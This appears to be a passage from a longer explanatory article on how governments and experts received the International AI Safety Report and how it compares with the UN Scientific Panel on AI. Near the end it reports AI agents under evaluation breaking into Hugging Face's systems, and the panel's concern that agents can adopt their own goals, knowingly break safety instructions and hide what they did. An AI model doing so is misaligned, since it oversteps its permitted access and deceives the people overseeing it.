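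As of early December 2026, neither the UK government nor Bengio appears to have announced a new host, a third edition or a Chair for that edition. The UK's commitment to host has no end date, so the secretariat can presumably stay at AISI in the meantime. The UK government's web page for the 2025 edition directs readers to the Report's own website for "future reports", which suggests that more were expected. However, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not mention another edition in his foreword to the 2026 edition, though he promised continued support for international partnerships and for AISI.

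A third edition could be under way even though none has been announced. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication.

Each possible host has drawbacks. The OECD already has a seat on the panel, and its research on future scenarios contributed to the 2026 edition, but China and India are not OECD members. Mila already employs part of the secretariat and holds the writers' contracts. Moving everything there would reduce the UK's influence but would put the whole project inside the institute that Bengio founded.

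The UN has the widest membership and now has its own Scientific Panel. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026) says the panel's members serve until 11 February 2029. Their term began nine days after the second edition came out. If Bengio chairs a third edition before 2029, it will be the first he publishes while also co-chairing the UN's panel.

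## How were the report's conclusions received?

Governments gave the Report their clearest support at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the month the interim version came out. They left it out of the texts they agreed to at the next two summits, and in 2026 the United States withdrew its backing. By then the UN had its own scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as one of its two chairs.

### From Seoul to Delhi

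In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration that mentions the Report only in an annex. In that annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, they said they intended to use assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". No later summit text makes as strong a commitment, though "where appropriate" lets each government decide when it applies.

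The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They noted the interim report, resolved to work together on future reports and looked forward to the full edition. Of the 30 countries with a seat on the advisory panel, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign.

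The ministers also described abilities that could make AI severely dangerous, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight. The interim report covers both subjects, but the ministers did not cite it for either, so it is unclear whether they relied on it.

The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, does not mention it. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel at the UN. A draft dated 30 January, included in Transformer's *Leaked*, does not mention the Report either, so negotiators did not remove a reference to it in the last days. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction". The US and the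 UK, whose government had commissioned the Report, refused to sign the statement, as Business Standard reported.

The Delhi declaration of February 2026 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) mentions neither the Report nor the UN panel. On safety, its signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which officials circulated a week after the Report's second edition came out, also mentions neither the Report nor the panel.

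| Text | Signatories | Reference to the Report | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annex to the Seoul Declaration | 10 countries, EU | Intention to use it to guide policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Notes the interim report and supports later ones | Yes | Yes | No |
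| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | None | No | No | Yes |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded that the Delhi summit had moved the international agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development. This shift is probably a better explanation for the report's omission than disagreement with its findings, since the governments also left out the UN's panel.

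### Praise from ministers

The ministers who wrote forewords were more generous. In the interim report, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, hoped it would spur research and policy. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, expected it to provide "vital groundwork for global collaboration", but wanted ways of reducing risk that would suit developing countries as well as developed ones.

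In the 2025 edition, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK called the Report a "global reference point" and said it laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris. They also wrote that nobody would adopt AI without safety. The French government then hosted the Paris summit, whose final statement did not mention the Report.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has forewords by Kanishka Narayan of the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India. Narayan called it "an essential tool". Vaishnaw engaged more with the content, highlighting "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain protective measures if a model reaches a certain capability level. He described global frameworks for managing AI risk as still immature. He also wrote that the edition reviews the concentration of power, although Bengio and the writers had dropped the section on market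 concentration.

None of the six ministers promised to act on a particular finding. They all belonged to governments hosting a summit or the secretariat, so their praise is weak evidence of what the other 26 countries on the panel thought.

### The United States withdraws

The US took part in the Report from the start. Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. By July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, the UK government was listing Abby Warren in his place. The US apparently stayed on the panel until at least November.

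The second edition does not name the US. In an interview that month, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

To say the US refused to "sign" the Report is imprecise, because governments do not formally approve it. The US presumably refused to have its name on the list. It could have stayed on and published a dissent, as Ireland's member did in 2024. It left without a public explanation, so nobody outside the process knows which passages, if any, it disliked.

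The US refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international bodies. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But 16 days after the second edition came out, the US endorsed the Delhi declaration. Brookings took this as a sign that Washington might support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. The Report is also voluntary and non-binding, so opposition to global governance would not fully explain the refusal. One guess is that the US objected to the Report's subject or emphasis, since the Report is mostly about the dangers of AI and the Delhi declaration hardly mentions them.

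The decision probably made little difference to the text. The US had already given its comments, researchers at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford had helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all reviewed a draft. No government had endorsed the Report's findings, so the Report did not lose an endorsement.

The political damage is greater, because the US now has no panel member to promote the findings at home. The findings also matter most there. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15%.

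Bengio and the writers could also have been more open about a country leaving the panel. The second edition's description of the panel does not mention this, so readers can discover it only by comparing the list of members with an earlier one.

### Use in policy

A government can publicise the Report without relying on it. The Australian government has a web page that introduces the 2025 edition and names its Australian contributors. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the 2026 edition highlighted China's AI safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Such coverage suggests that the Chinese government is comfortable with the Report, but it does not show that any Chinese official used the Report to make a decision.

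Researchers and advisers have used the report's content more directly. The Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for safety research, built on the 2025 edition. In California, the academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI also drew on that edition in their June 2025 report.

Some of this influence probably comes from the people involved rather than the text. Bengio helped plan the Singapore Consensus, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the California report and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with Daniel Privitera, then the Report's lead writer, as a vice-chair. If the code and the Report agree on a point, that could be because the drafters followed the Report or because some of them helped write both.

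The ban on policy recommendations makes influence even harder to trace, since there is no list of proposals to compare with a new law.

### Criticism of the Report

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, criticised the interim report as too gloomy. In her "science fiction" remark, which wasn't aimed at the Report, Bouverot dismissed a whole category of risk that the Report covers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that AI can bring significant benefits, but argue that people will realise them fully only if the risks are managed. That explains why they concentrate on risks, but it doesn't answer Seoighe's worry that bleak language could put policymakers off.

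Bengio himself criticized the interim report in a closing note, writing that the short deadline had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next edition to draw on more research and, in some cases, to be more explicit about how convincing a study's methods were. He also promised more detail on the environment and on the global "AI divide", meaning unequal access to AI's benefits.

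The 2025 edition has sections on the environment and on the divide in AI research, but Bengio and the writers cut both from the second edition a year later, leaving such subjects to the UN panel and others. This division of labour is reasonable, but the UN panel published nothing until five months after the second edition, so in the meantime governments had no up-to-date review of those subjects from either body.

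The Report also relies on tests that may overstate what AI can do. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a well-known programming test in which up to 35% of a model's output matched the test problems word for word, compared with 18% on similar tests. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. The update also warns that developers and researchers run most evaluations only in English. Readers can therefore discount the scores, but they have few independent measurements to use instead.

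The lack of recommendations has drawbacks too. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify the levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer found no discussion of such thresholds in the Paris draft, which Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called a "wasted opportunity". He was criticising the governments, which had made the promise but had also barred the scientists best placed to suggest thresholds from recommending any.

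### The UN sets up its own panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

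| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Support from the countries at Bletchley Park | Resolution of the UN General Assembly |
| Choice of chair | The UK appointed Bengio | The members elected Bengio and Ressa |
| Choice of experts | Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
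| Final text | Bengio decides | Broad consensus of the members |
| Funding | No published budget; the UK hosts the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, in undisclosed amounts |
| Main audience | AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The UN panel also represents more of the world. It has eight members from African countries and includes members from Russia and Iran, neither of which has a seat on the Report's advisory panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, but governments still care who they are. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia nominated. China wanted the panel to make building up countries' AI capacity a "core issue".

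The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The *Preliminary Report* covers much that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves out, including agriculture, education, children's rights and the environment.

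The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI next published a brief on a single incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel announced its conclusions on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio said researchers had long expected control to be at risk when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is able to pursue that goal, and works in surroundings that let it do so. He said that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

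The panel's simplest explanation for the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were lagging behind capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

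### Do the two bodies duplicate each other?

The UN panel's work overlaps a good deal with the Report. Its preliminary report is mainly about general-purpose AI, and the panel's members use the Report's term "evidence dilemma". At least five of the 40 members have also worked on the Report: Bengio; Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report's advisory panel; Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers; and Hoda Heidari, who helped to write the first two publications. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, has been the UN's nominee to the Report's advisory panel.

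The United Nations says its panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The claim about a gap is hard to reconcile with the Report, which had already reached its second edition. The contrast is fairer, since the Report still has no permanent host institution.

The Report goes into more depth than the UN's preliminary report. The main text of its 2026 edition is about 130 pages long, including eight on loss of control, while the UN's report covers everything from chip supply to child safety in about 35 pages. A government official would learn more about a particular frontier risk from the Report but would need the UN's to learn how AI affects schools or farms.

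The UN panel has a more reliable audience than the Report. It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue, whose first session in July 2026 brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings. The Report's place on the agenda depends on who hosts the next AI summit, and although it was on the agenda in Paris and Delhi, neither summit's final text mentioned it. The brief on Hugging Face shows that the UN panel can respond to a single event within months. If it keeps doing so, Bengio will have to explain what another Key Update would add.

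### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent of industry or governments. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Several of their points about the panel also apply to the Report.

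The Report is less transparent about its funding than the UN panel. The panel names its donors, but not how much each gave or on what conditions, while the Report has no published budget. The panel's members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. The Report has no published individual declarations either.

Tucker and colleagues also point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' own safety assessments, yet bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One example they give is the estimate of how quickly AI agents are doubling the length of tasks they can complete. The Report uses the same kind of estimate, though its writers mark the sources that come largely from AI companies.

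Their complaint about hidden disagreement fits the Report less well. The UN panel's members declare a "broad consensus" and note that no member has to endorse every point. The Report is more specific about disagreement. For example, it gives the range of expert opinion on loss of control, and Bengio printed Seoighe's objections. The main exception is the unexplained departure of the US.

Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio and colleagues gave reasons for narrowing the Report to emerging risks, but the decision was up to the Chair, who is known for his concern about those risks. The published explanation mentions "extensive consultation" but doesn't identify who was consulted or what they said.

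The United Nations says its panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. The same problem applies to the Report's secretariat, because most of its named staff work for a UK government body that studies the same risks.
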